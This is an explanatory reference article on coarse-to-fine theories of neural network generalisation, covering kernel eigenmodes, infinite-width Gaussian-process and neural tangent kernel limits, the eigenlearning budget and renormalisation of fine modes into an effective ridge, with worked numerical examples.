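# Coarse-to-fine descriptions of neural network generalisation: renormalisation and Gaussian-limit theories

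## What does it mean to describe a trained network from coarse to fine?

Coarse-to-fine theories describe a trained neural network as a few broad patterns, which carry most of what the network has learned, and a large amount of fine detail that behaves roughly like random noise. Physicists and machine-learning theorists developed them to explain generalisation, meaning low error on new data from the same source as the training data. The mathematics comes partly from statistics (kernels and Gaussian processes) and partly from physics (renormalisation).

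A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a network that classifies images takes a list of pixel values as input. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of those values and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the last layer gives a score to each possible answer. The width, N, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the training-set size, P, is the number of training examples. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on those P examples. The test error is the error on examples held out of training.

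### Why generalisation is puzzling

A learner could reach zero training loss by memorising the examples, without learning anything that applies to new data. Classical learning theory addresses this problem through the generalisation gap, the difference between a function's error rate on fresh data and its error rate on the training sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the central theorem. With enough data, the gap is probably small for every function the learner could return, provided that the class of these functions is not too flexible (able to fit arbitrary labels). The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit any labels.

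Large networks belong to such a class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. One of them, a small version of the Inception image classifier, had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for each training image. It classified every training image correctly and got between 86 and 89 per cent of the test images right. When the researchers replaced the training labels with random ones and changed nothing else, the network again reached 100 per cent on the training images but only 9.78 per cent on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, it reached 86 per cent on the test images even without the usual safeguards against memorising, so those safeguards do not explain the good result.

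A less famous experiment in the same paper, in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, matters more for coarse-to-fine theories. The networks still fitted every training label, including the false ones, and the test error rose steadily with the share of false labels until it reached the 90 per cent expected from guessing. So a network can hold a usable signal alongside a lot of memorised noise, which degrades the signal without wiping it out. A theory of generalisation has to explain how the two coexist.

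In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the true CIFAR-10 labels, and another 20 on one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels made similar predictions on unseen images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the images they had memorised but disagreed on new ones, and they grew more confident in these conflicting predictions as training went on. This suggests that true labels determine what a network does between its training examples, whereas under random labels it depends on the starting weights. The memorising networks were not plain lookup tables, because at a fixed batch size and learning rate they needed to see each example fewer times when the training set was larger. This happened even when the images were random pixels, and Attri and Guth have no mechanism for it.

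According to many proposed solutions, training favours simple functions among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, so calling a function simple does not explain why it generalises. Coarse-to-fine theories need the same kind of justification. A learner that favours broad patterns will do well only where the true answers consist mostly of broad patterns, which depends on the world rather than the learner. These theories improve on a bare appeal to simplicity by defining "broad" in a way we can compute.

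### Fitting a curve by its slow waves

Suppose someone wants to recover the temperature over a day from a few dozen thermometer readings. Any such curve is a sum of waves, starting with one that rises and falls once in the day, then one that does so twice, and so on up to rapid jitter. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that specifies how similar two inputs are to the learner, and so how far an answer learned on one carries over to the other. A bell-shaped kernel would be sensible here, because a noon reading is very useful for estimating the temperature at ten past twelve and much less useful for the evening.

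Now smear a curve out, replacing its value at each point by an average over its neighbours, with the kernel as the weights. Most curves change shape. The eigenmodes of the kernel are the patterns that keep their shape and change only in size:

∫ K(x, x′) φₖ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λₖ φₖ(x)

Here p(x′) is the density of the inputs, φₖ is the k-th eigenmode, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the factor by which smearing shrinks or stretches it. If the readings are spread evenly and the day is treated as a closed loop, the eigenmodes are exactly the waves. Smearing flattens a fast wave because its peaks and troughs cancel, but it barely changes a slow wave because neighbouring values are nearly equal, so the slow waves have the large eigenvalues.

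A pattern's eigenvalue also determines how quickly the learner picks it up. Under gradient descent, the standard small-step training method, the error in each pattern decays at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. By the time the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 1 has fallen to 1 per cent of its starting size, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 still has about 95 per cent of its error left. If training stops there, the learner has captured the daily rise and fall but hardly any of the jitter, which is useful if the jitter was mostly thermometer noise.

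The same kernel defines a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by the kernel. To draw a random function, one multiplies each eigenmode by an independent Gaussian number of variance λₖ and adds the results, so the slow waves in a typical draw are larger than the fast ones. These ideas apply to neural networks because, in the standard scaling, the output of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process and its training is regression with a kernel.

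Real networks show something like this preference. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the experiments behind "spectral bias", the tendency of deep networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a target much faster than the high-frequency parts. The kernel explanation is cleanest when the kernel stays fixed during training and the data are spread uniformly. Other data can reverse the order. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a calculation for data whose correlations oscillate at some frequency μ, in which the network learns frequencies near μ before lower ones. "Coarse" therefore has to mean "large eigenvalue for this learner on this data", which often but not always coincides with "smooth".

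### Averaging a grid of spins

Physicists met a problem of the same shape in magnets. In the simplest model, the Ising model, a magnet is a grid of atoms whose spins point up (+) or down (−), and each spin tends to line up with its neighbours, with a strength known as the coupling. Nobody needs the state of every atom to predict how a lump of iron behaves. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested grouping the spins into blocks. Take sixteen of them:

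```
+ +   + −
+ +   − −

+ −   + +
+ +   − +
```

The four blocks have averages of 1 and −0.5 in the top row, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Replacing each block with its majority sign (a coin toss can settle ties) gives a smaller grid, with + − in the top row and + + in the bottom row. This step, which removes the finest remaining variables by averaging over them, is called coarse-graining. The next step, rescaling, makes the distance between blocks the new unit of length, so that the small grid looks like a piece of the old one. Repeating both steps turns the four blocks into a single +.

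Renormalisation combines this blurring with a change to the remaining parameters that keeps coarse predictions correct. At a given temperature, the original spins and the block spins each follow a probability distribution. Physicists hope that the block spins behave like another magnet of the same kind with a different coupling. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) calls a system renormalisable when a change in its couplings can make up for the change of scale in this way. *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) writes the whole step as K′ = R(K), where K is the list of couplings before the step and K′ is the list after it. For most systems nobody can calculate R exactly, so applying the method takes skill in choosing approximations.

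The scale is the level of detail at which we view the system, and the cutoff is the finest detail the description still includes. A fixed point is a set of couplings K* that the step leaves unchanged, K* = R(K*). Close to a fixed point, each independent kind of small deviation grows or shrinks by a constant factor at every step. A parameter is relevant if its influence grows as repeated steps remove fine detail, irrelevant if its influence shrinks, and marginal in the borderline case. For a magnet near its critical temperature, where magnetism sets in, the relevant parameters are the distance from that temperature and the external magnetic field. Almost everything else about the atoms is irrelevant, which is why, as Efrati and colleagues note, the Ising model describes the transition between liquid and gas equally well.

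One fixed point matters more than the others for neural networks, and it needs no magnets. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, takes independent random numbers from one distribution, adds them in pairs, divides each sum by √2 and repeats. A bell curve centred on zero comes out of this unchanged, so it is a fixed point, the Gaussian fixed point. A small deviation of order k from the bell curve gets multiplied by 2^(1−k/2) at each step:

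| Deviation from the bell curve | Factor per step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean (k = 1) | 1.41 | relevant |
| Change of variance (k = 2) | 1 | marginal |
| Skew (k = 3) | 0.71 | irrelevant |
| Weight of the tails (k = 4) | 0.5 | irrelevant |

*Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) gives the same calculation for coin tosses, using cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution's mean, variance, skew, tails and finer features of shape, in that order. A fair coin scored +1 or −1 has a fourth cumulant of −2, which is about as far from a bell curve as possible. After four rounds, when each sum contains sixteen coins, the fourth cumulant is −0.125, and after ten rounds it is about −0.002. This is the central limit theorem in the form of renormalisation, where the details of the original distribution are irrelevant in the technical sense and only its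 mean and variance remain.

All of this assumed independence. Jona-Lasinio then considers spins that depend on one another at every distance, and finds that some forms of dependence make the Gaussian fixed point unstable. A deviation in the tails now grows, and at the critical temperature the averages settle on a non-Gaussian distribution. The independence assumption causes much of the difficulty for networks. The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect Gaussian noise from a network's fine detail only if the pieces of that detail are nearly independent, and training can easily correlate them.

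### Three separate claims

When the same scheme is applied to a network, the patterns it has learned take the place of the spins, and a measure of fineness, such as the eigenvalue, takes the place of the block size. Removing the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues first gives a series of descriptions at different levels of detail, from coarse to fine. The residual is whatever a given coarse description leaves out. Renormalisation is useful only if coarse behaviour depends on the fine detail through just a few summary numbers, such as the variance of the residual. This condition is called separation of scales.

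Someone who says that networks are "coarse signal plus noise" may be making any of three claims. (The labels are this reference's own.)

- The ordering claim: networks learn coarse structure before fine structure.
- The sufficiency claim: the coarse part, with the residual treated as noise, accounts for generalisation.
- The Gaussian-residual claim: the residual is statistically close to Gaussian noise.

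Each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. For example, suppose the correct outputs are a fine checkerboard of +1 and −1 added to a faint slope. A learner with spectral bias learns the slope first and the checkerboard much later, as the ordering claim requires. But a description that keeps only the slope omits nearly all of the correct output, and the omitted part is a regular pattern of two values, very different from Gaussian noise.

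For sufficiency on its own, take a learner that solves for all its coefficients in a single calculation, so that there is no order of learning to speak of. Say it ends up with the correct slow wave plus a small error of +ε or −ε at each point, as if by coin toss. The slow wave and the size of the error together account for its performance, though the error is not remotely bell-shaped. Squared error is in fact blind to the difference. If c is the coarse part, r the residual and y the right answer, then

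E[(c + r − y)²] = E[(c − y)²] + E[r²]

whenever r is uncorrelated with c − y. Only the variance of r about zero enters. The shape of the residual starts to matter when someone asks about rare, large mistakes.

Suppose the same one-step learner exactly recovers a target drawn at random from a Gaussian process with plenty of fine detail. The fine part of the learned function passes any test for being Gaussian, but it is also correct, and replacing it with fresh Gaussian noise of the same size would ruin the predictions. A bell-shaped histogram, such as one of a network's small weights, is therefore weak evidence that the values in it can be discarded.

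### Who proposes such accounts

The idea that neural networks could be understood with the methods of statistical physics predates the current programme. One line of work treats a network as a field theory, a framework physicists use to describe very many interacting quantities. It starts from infinite width, where the neurons do not interact, and adds corrections in powers of 1/N, where N is the width. Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin published a book on this approach in 2022. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a wider effort to build a quantitative theory of training, modelled on physics.

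The claims about coarse signal and Gaussian residual come in their present form largely from a group at Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety research organisation formerly known as PIBBSS. The group published a post titled *Renormalization Redux* in early 2025, followed by a roadmap and a call for collaborators on 31 March. In its most definite statement, a reply to a reader's questions under the post, the group says it hopes that a hierarchy of simpler and more complicated descriptions can capture most of what AI systems learn. Once some coarse interpretation "correctly captures all generalizing behaviors", perhaps after denoising, the group expects "the last and finest emergent layer" to be perturbatively Gaussian, meaning Gaussian up to small, calculable corrections. The sufficiency claim is therefore a hope in that reply, and the Gaussian-residual claim is a prediction that depends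 on it. The ordering claim comes separately from experiments on spectral bias.

Neither author thinks that AI systems as a whole are close to Gaussian, because a Gaussian model can represent only correlations in the data. They call it "a big accident" that Gaussian methods can learn MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that theorists often use to test their ideas. One of them admits to being more bullish about the picture than the other. A footnote to *Renormalization Redux* acknowledges that physicists' enthusiasm for the approach may partly reflect academic bias, since the prospect of a practical use for their tools is especially tempting to high-energy theorists.

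A year later the group and physicists from several universities set out a longer programme in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026). It is aimed mainly at interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Greenspan and colleagues say the programme is worth pursuing even if today's networks are not "renormalisable in a strict field-theoretic sense", and they expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence". One reason is that a magnet has an obvious scale, distance, and a network does not. Their candidates for a network's scale include the eigenvalues of a kernel, the noise level in an image generator and the granularity of text. They suspect that the right scale, if it exists, combines several of these. They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" parameters, known from physics, which shrink under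 coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

The same gap appears in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which applies renormalisation to grokking. In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. There is no agreed way to match the quantities used in physics to those in a training run, so the paper has to choose its own. The training epoch plays the role of temperature, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) plays the role of an external field.

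## What does a very wide network learn, and in what order?

For an infinitely wide network, theorists can calculate most of what the coarse-to-fine picture describes: which patterns the network learns from P examples, in what order, and how much error remains. The calculation starts from a network whose weights are still random.

### A sum of many random neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output:

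f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

Here wⱼ is the list of weights going into neuron j, φ is the nonlinear function the neuron applies, and aⱼ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Before training, all the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1, so the output for a given input is a sum of N independent terms from the same distribution. If each term has finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as N grows. The factor 1/√N keeps the output's size steady, because N terms with random signs mostly cancel and add up to only about √N. This is the same adding and rescaling that leads to the Gaussian fixed point, so doubling the width halves the deviation from a Gaussian in the tails.

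The outputs for two inputs x and x′ come from the same random neurons, so they are correlated. The vector form of the theorem covers this case. It makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian, so the untrained network is a Gaussian process with the kernel

K(x, x′) = average of φ(w·x) φ(w·x′) over random w

Two inputs are similar for this learner if random neurons tend to respond to both in the same way.

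Neal (1994) gave this argument in a University of Toronto technical report. Neal was interested in Bayesian learning, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. The infinite limit showed that such a learner does not need to restrict the number of neurons, contrary to the usual advice at the time to keep networks small to avoid overfitting. Williams pointed out in *Computing with infinite networks* that the argument proves a limiting Gaussian process exists but does not give its kernel, and then calculated the kernel for particular choices of φ. When φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve, and all inputs have length 1, the kernel is K = (2/π) arcsin(2c/3), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Inputs with c = 0.5 have outputs with a correlation of about 0.47, and inputs at right angles have uncorrelated outputs.

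In the Gaussian limit, which requires outgoing weights with finite variance, each neuron's share of the output shrinks to nothing. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes the hidden units as "individually of no importance". Neal also considers outgoing weights from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance, such as the Cauchy. With a different scaling, the sum still has a limit, but the limit is not Gaussian, and a few neurons keep a large effect however wide the network becomes. Those neurons can represent features found in the data.

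### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers the argument repeats. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, let the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Each second-layer neuron receives a sum over the first layer, so its input is Gaussian. Any two of these neurons have uncorrelated inputs, because their incoming weights are independent, and Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The third layer therefore receives another sum of independent terms. The kernel of each layer follows from the one before:

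Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · average of φ(u) φ(u′)

The average is over a Gaussian pair (u, u′) whose variances and covariance come from the previous kernel. σ_w² sets the size of the random weights, and σ_b² sets the size of the constants added at each neuron. For each pair of inputs, only the two variances and the covariance pass from one layer to the next, so a network with millions of weights reduces to a short calculation.

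In a real network, every layer has finite width, so the first layer's outputs are only roughly Gaussian and the second layer's neurons are not quite independent. These errors could in principle build up. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved that the Gaussian limit still holds when all the layers widen together, at any relative rates, rather than one at a time. Their proof requires that φ grow at most linearly, which is true of nearly all the functions in use. They also describe an artificial φ for which the result fails, because it turns a Gaussian input into a Cauchy output, which has no well-defined mean.

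Similar limits exist for convolutional networks, as the number of channels grows, and for transformers, as the number of attention heads grows. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, list these cases but add that practical networks rarely reach the limit.

### Training as kernel regression

A Bayesian learner trains such a network by keeping only those random functions that fit the training examples. Its average prediction is

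f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the P training inputs, K is the P × P table of similarities among those inputs, I is the identity matrix and y lists the training answers. The number δ is the ridge, which represents noise in the answers. This formula is kernel regression. Gradient descent on the output weights alone gives the same average prediction with δ = 0.

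Most people train all the layers, and then a different kernel applies. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found it by following the output instead of the weights. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error. Gradient descent moves each weight θ in proportion to its effect on the loss, which changes the output at any input x at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/P) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

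Θ(x, x′) = sum over all weights θ of ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ

The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that corrects the answer at x′ also moves the answer at x. These equations hold for a network of any width, but they are generally hard to use because Θ depends on the weights, which change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width Θ is the same for every random start, because it is an average over a vast number of weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. This leaves a linear equation, whose solution at the end of training is kernel regression with Θ in place of K, plus a term left over from the random starting function.

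That leftover is zero at the training inputs and random everywhere else. Across random initialisations it is exactly Gaussian, and averaging the predictions of many trained networks would remove it. It is a simple example of a Gaussian residual, but it describes variation between networks, so one network's errors need not look Gaussian across inputs.

### Why the hidden neurons barely change

A constant kernel means that the hidden neurons respond to inputs at the end of training almost as they did at the start. The network can still learn a task because it has so many neurons that tiny changes in each add up to a substantial change in its output.

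In the earlier network with one hidden layer, changing a weight by 1 changes the output by about 1/√N. Training has to change the output by about 1. If every weight moves by about 1/√N in whichever direction helps, each contributes about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N, and N neurons together contribute about 1. At a width of 10,000, a weight needs to move by only about 1 per cent of its starting size. These small changes add up because they all push the output in a useful direction. The starting weights are a hundred times larger but produce an output of similar size, because their signs are random and their effects mostly cancel.

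Because each neuron's response changes by only about 1/√N, the derivatives that make up Θ do too. The network then behaves like a straight-line approximation to its dependence on the weights (its first-order Taylor expansion). In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved this for learning rates below a threshold. They also trained networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 handwritten digits. The relative change in the first and last sets of weights shrank as 1/√N, and the change in the middle ones shrank faster, as 1/N.

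The lower layers of a very wide network learn too. A 2026 blog post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, describes the limit as one in which only the last layer learns, but the counting above applies equally to the weights going into the hidden neurons. Jacot and colleagues separate the tangent kernel into one term for the last layer and another for the lower layers, and the second does not vanish. Each weight changes only a tiny amount, but the combined effect on the output is not small. However, the lower layers cannot adapt their features to the task. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan consider this the main shortcoming of the limit, and theories that replace the factor 1/√N with 1/N avoid it.

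### The order of learning in time

With a constant kernel, the linear equation for the output separates into one independent equation per eigenmode. The modes therefore behave like the waves in the temperature curve, and the error in mode i on the training inputs after training time t is

errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) · exp(−λᵢ t)

Jacot and colleagues calculated the first three eigenvalues for a batch of 512 MNIST digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limit. The eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode is nearly a constant function, so the network learns the average answer first. The error in this mode falls to 1 per cent of its initial value by about t = 100, when the second and third modes still have about 90 and 92 per cent of theirs. The error in the second mode reaches 1 per cent at about t = 4,300.

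A network trained to the end fits every mode on its training inputs and may still do well on new inputs, so stopping training before the network learns the noisy modes cannot fully explain generalisation.

### How far P examples reach

After complete training, the number of examples limits what the network has learned. A fast wave and a slow wave can pass through the same few points, so those points don't determine which wave is correct. Of the functions that fit the data, kernel regression selects the one with the smallest penalty. Modes with smaller eigenvalues carry a larger penalty, so it fits ambiguous data mostly with the coarse modes, which have larger eigenvalues.

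Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average result over all possible training sets with the replica method, a technique physicists developed for disordered magnets. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, obtained equivalent formulas with simpler algebra, in which the main step is to work out the effect of removing a single mode. They express everything through the learnability of a mode. If the correct function is exactly mode i, its learnability Lᵢ is the fraction of that mode that appears in the learned function, averaged over training sets. It runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned), and

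Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The effective ridge κ is the same for all modes. Its value is the positive solution of

P = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

At zero ridge the last term vanishes, so the learnabilities of all the modes add up to P. Each training example adds one unit to this total. With a positive ridge, the total is P − δ/κ.

The budget is an exact theorem for kernel regression on any training set, provided the table of similarities K has an inverse. At zero ridge, kernel regression is a projection, which keeps the part of a function that lies in a smaller space and drops the rest. Here P examples define a space of P dimensions, and the learnabilities are the diagonal entries of the projection matrix. They sum to P because the diagonal of any projection matrix sums to the dimension of the space it projects onto. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) describes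 the result as a zero-sum competition, since a kernel that raises the learnability of one mode must lower that of others.

The formula for Lᵢ has a weaker basis. Its derivation treats the values of the eigenmodes at random inputs as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not, and Simon and colleagues call the argument non-rigorous. They checked it against kernel regression and against trained networks of width 500, and found good agreement on small tasks. Canatar and colleagues need P to be large in principle, but in their experiments the formula for the average error worked with as few as a handful of examples. (Their κ is P times the one used here.)

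### A worked spectrum

Suppose there is no ridge and there are infinitely many modes with eigenvalues λᵢ = 1/i², so mode 1 has eigenvalue 1 and mode 2 has 0.25. The sum in the κ equation then has a closed form, which gives κ ≈ (π/(2P + 1))² for all but the smallest P. With P = 100 training examples, κ is about 0.00024.

The table shows how well the learner captures several modes. The last column gives the test error when the correct function is that mode alone, scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1.

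| Mode | Eigenvalue | Learnability | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.00024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.000025 | 0.09 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 1.97 |

The learner captures modes with eigenvalues well above κ almost completely and those well below it hardly at all. Mode 64, whose eigenvalue is about equal to κ, is half learned. κ is therefore a soft cutoff between the coarse modes the learner captures and the fine modes it doesn't. Learnability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the eigenvalue drops by a factor of 81, from 9κ to κ/9, which in this spectrum covers modes 21 to 192. About half the budget of 100 goes to the first 64 modes and the rest to the infinite tail, including about 4 units for modes past the thousandth.

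More examples move the cutoff towards smaller eigenvalues, but learnability plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue keeps the same S-shaped curve. Simon and colleagues work out in detail an analogy with the simplest model of a metal, where the same curve gives the probability that an electron occupies a given energy level. With 200 examples, κ falls to about 0.00006 and the halfway point moves to mode 128. Modes near the cutoff gain most from each new example, because the network has already learned most of those far above it and can still learn very little of those far below it.

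### Test error and overfitting

Write vᵢ for the amount of mode i in the correct function and σ² for the variance of random noise in the answers. The expected squared error on new examples with equally noisy answers is

test error = E₀ · [ Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ² ],  with E₀ = P / (P − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

The bracket is the error of the average prediction. Each mode contributes the part of the correct function that the learner missed in that mode, and the noise contributes in full. Noise has exactly the same effect as a part of the correct function in a mode with zero learnability. This equivalence is the starting point for treating unlearned patterns as noise.

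The overfitting factor E₀ is there because no learner gets the average training set. The coefficient it finds for mode i varies from one training set to another, and Simon and colleagues give the variance as the test error times Lᵢ²/P. Adding these variances to the bracket gives

test error = bracket + test error · Σᵢ Lᵢ² / P

and solving for the test error produces E₀. In words, whatever the learner fails to fit correctly disturbs its estimates of the modes it can fit, and this adds to the error.

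In the worked spectrum the squared learnabilities add up to about 49.75, so E₀ = 100/50.25, or about 2. This value explains the bottom of the table. Missing mode 1,000 completely should give an error of 1, but the learner also fits the mode's values at the 100 training points with a mixture of coarser modes, and this false pattern adds nearly as much error again. For any mode beyond about the hundredth, the learner has a larger error than if it always predicted zero. According to a formula in the same paper, the first few examples increase the error for any mode whose eigenvalue is below a certain threshold. Here the threshold is about 0.33, so this happens to every mode except the first.

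Overfitting is far worse when a kernel cuts off sharply, with large eigenvalues for a fixed set of coarse modes and zero for everything else. If 100 modes have equal eigenvalues and there are no others, then with 50 examples each mode has learnability 0.5 and E₀ is 2. E₀ rises to 10 with 90 examples and 100 with 99. As P approaches the number of available modes, the learner has to fit all the noise with coarse patterns. Canatar and colleagues attribute peaks of this kind in the test error, known as double descent, to the variation between training sets. With eigenvalues of 1/i², the noise can spread over the long tail of modes, and E₀ stays near 2 however many examples there are.

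A ridge also reduces overfitting. Adding δ = 0.05 to the worked example raises κ to about 0.001 and lowers E₀ from 2 to about 1.3, but it also moves the halfway point down from mode 64 to about mode 32. Whether this helps depends on how much of the correct function lies between those two modes and how noisy the answers are.

Stopping training early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge, so the order in which a network learns over time is connected to the order in which it learns with more data. Simon and colleagues match a training time t to a ridge of P/t. Well before t = 1/κ, with κ taken at zero ridge, the cutoff sits at an eigenvalue of about 1/t. Training time then limits learning, and extra examples make little difference. Long after that point, the limit is the amount of data, so training for longer has little effect. In the worked example, the changeover comes at around t =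 4,100.

### When the order helps

A preference for coarse modes helps only if the correct function lies mostly in them. Canatar and colleagues call this match task-model alignment and measure it with the cumulative power C(i), the share of the correct function (by squared size) in the first i modes. If C(i) rises quickly with i, a few examples are enough to learn the function.

One test used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, and then 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, so judging by the kernel alone, the tasks should be equally hard. But the cumulative power rose much faster for 0s and 1s, and the error on them fell faster as training examples were added. The theory's predicted curves matched both results closely. A comparison of MNIST with CIFAR-10 under another kernel showed the same pattern. The eigenvalues were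 similar but the cumulative power was very different, and learning was faster where the power was concentrated in the first modes.

The parity of a string of d bits, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, is an extreme case of bad alignment. The rule is simple, but flipping any one bit reverses the answer, so parity has no coarse structure. Simon and colleagues apply the budget to any kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, which includes the tangent kernels of ordinary fully connected networks. For odd d, parity has the lowest learnability in a group of 2^(d−1) modes. With P training examples, these modes share at most P units of learnability, so parity gets at most P/2^(d−1). For 21 bits, bringing the squared error below 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

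## How can the patterns a network has not learned be treated as noise?

In kernel regression, unlearnable parts of the correct function affect the test error exactly as random noise does. Renormalisation uses this equivalence to remove the fine modes, and adjusts the ridge to make up for them.

### Why a fine pattern looks like noise

Suppose the temperature curve contains a ripple that repeats every minute. A few dozen readings taken at random times fall at random points in the ripple's cycle, so their deviations from the smooth curve look unrelated to one another. Someone who fits only slow waves can't distinguish these deviations from random thermometer errors, and should fit each reading a little less closely. In kernel regression, the ridge controls how closely the fit follows the readings.

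The κ equation gives the size of the adjustment. Mode i uses λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the budget of P units. When λᵢ is much smaller than κ, this is nearly λᵢ/κ, which has the same form as the ridge's own term, δ/κ. A set of fine modes with total eigenvalue c therefore uses up the budget almost exactly as an extra ridge of size c would:

P ≈ Σ over kept modes of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + (δ + c)/κ

The replacement overstates each removed mode's share by a factor of 1 + λᵢ/κ, so it works well when λᵢ is far below κ and badly when λᵢ is close to κ. The table shows the results for the earlier spectrum, λᵢ = 1/i² with P = 100 and no ridge, where κ is about 0.00024.

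| Modes removed | Total eigenvalue c | Budget used, counted as ridge | Budget used, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 0.0010 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| above 200 | 0.0050 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| above 100 | 0.0100 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| above 64 | 0.0155 | 63.5 | 50.0 |

Replacing the infinitely many modes above mode 200 with a single number introduces an error of about 0.65 units in the budget, which is less than 1 per cent of P. Solving for κ again raises κ by about 1.3 per cent and moves the halfway point from mode 64.0 to mode 63.6.

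Predicting the test error requires a second number, the amount of the correct function that lay in the removed modes, which is added to the noise variance σ². If the squared coefficients vᵢ² are also 1/i², this amount is again about 0.005, and the reduced description gives a test error of 0.0247, compared with 0.0244 from the full formula. The reduced description is less accurate when the correct function is concentrated just past the cut. For a function that consists of mode 201 alone, it gives 1.95 instead of the full formula's 1.64, because it ignores the roughly 9 per cent of that mode that the learner captures.

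### Removing the modes in thin slices

*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, 2024) derives this rule as a renormalisation flow. It starts from Gaussian process regression and averages the prediction over possible draws of the training set. To simplify the algebra, it lets the number of examples vary randomly around P, which makes little difference when P is large.

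The average they need is that of a logarithm, log Z, where Z is a normalising factor from which one can derive every prediction. Averages of logarithms are hard, so they use the replica method, which rests on the identity

log Z = limit of (Z^M − 1)/M as M → 0

For a whole number M, Z^M describes M copies of the learner trained on the same data, and its average can often be calculated. One works out the answer for whole numbers, then treats M as a continuous variable and lets it shrink to zero. Ringel and colleagues point out that this step is ambiguous, because adding a function such as sin(πM), which is zero at every whole number, would leave all the calculated values unchanged. They say the simplest choice is typically good enough. The derivation of the ridge flow is therefore not a rigorous proof.

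When the ridge is strong and the examples are many, the modes in the averaged theory are independent, and mode i has learnability λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ/P). This is called the equivalent kernel limit. Outside it, the averaging couples the modes to one another, since patterns that are unrelated over all inputs can look alike on a finite sample. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues deal with the coupling by removing the modes with the smallest eigenvalues in thin slices. Each slice has a total eigenvalue much smaller than the current ridge. They treat the values of the removed modes at a random input as Gaussian and independent of the kept modes, and retain only the largest term in the result. The slice then has a single effect, which is to add its total eigenvalue to the ridge. After many slices with total eigenvalue c,

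new ridge = δ + c

In the analogy with magnets, the ridge corresponds to the coupling that changes at each step, and the fine modes affect the coarse ones only through c. This is a very simple form of scale separation. The scheme has no rescaling step.

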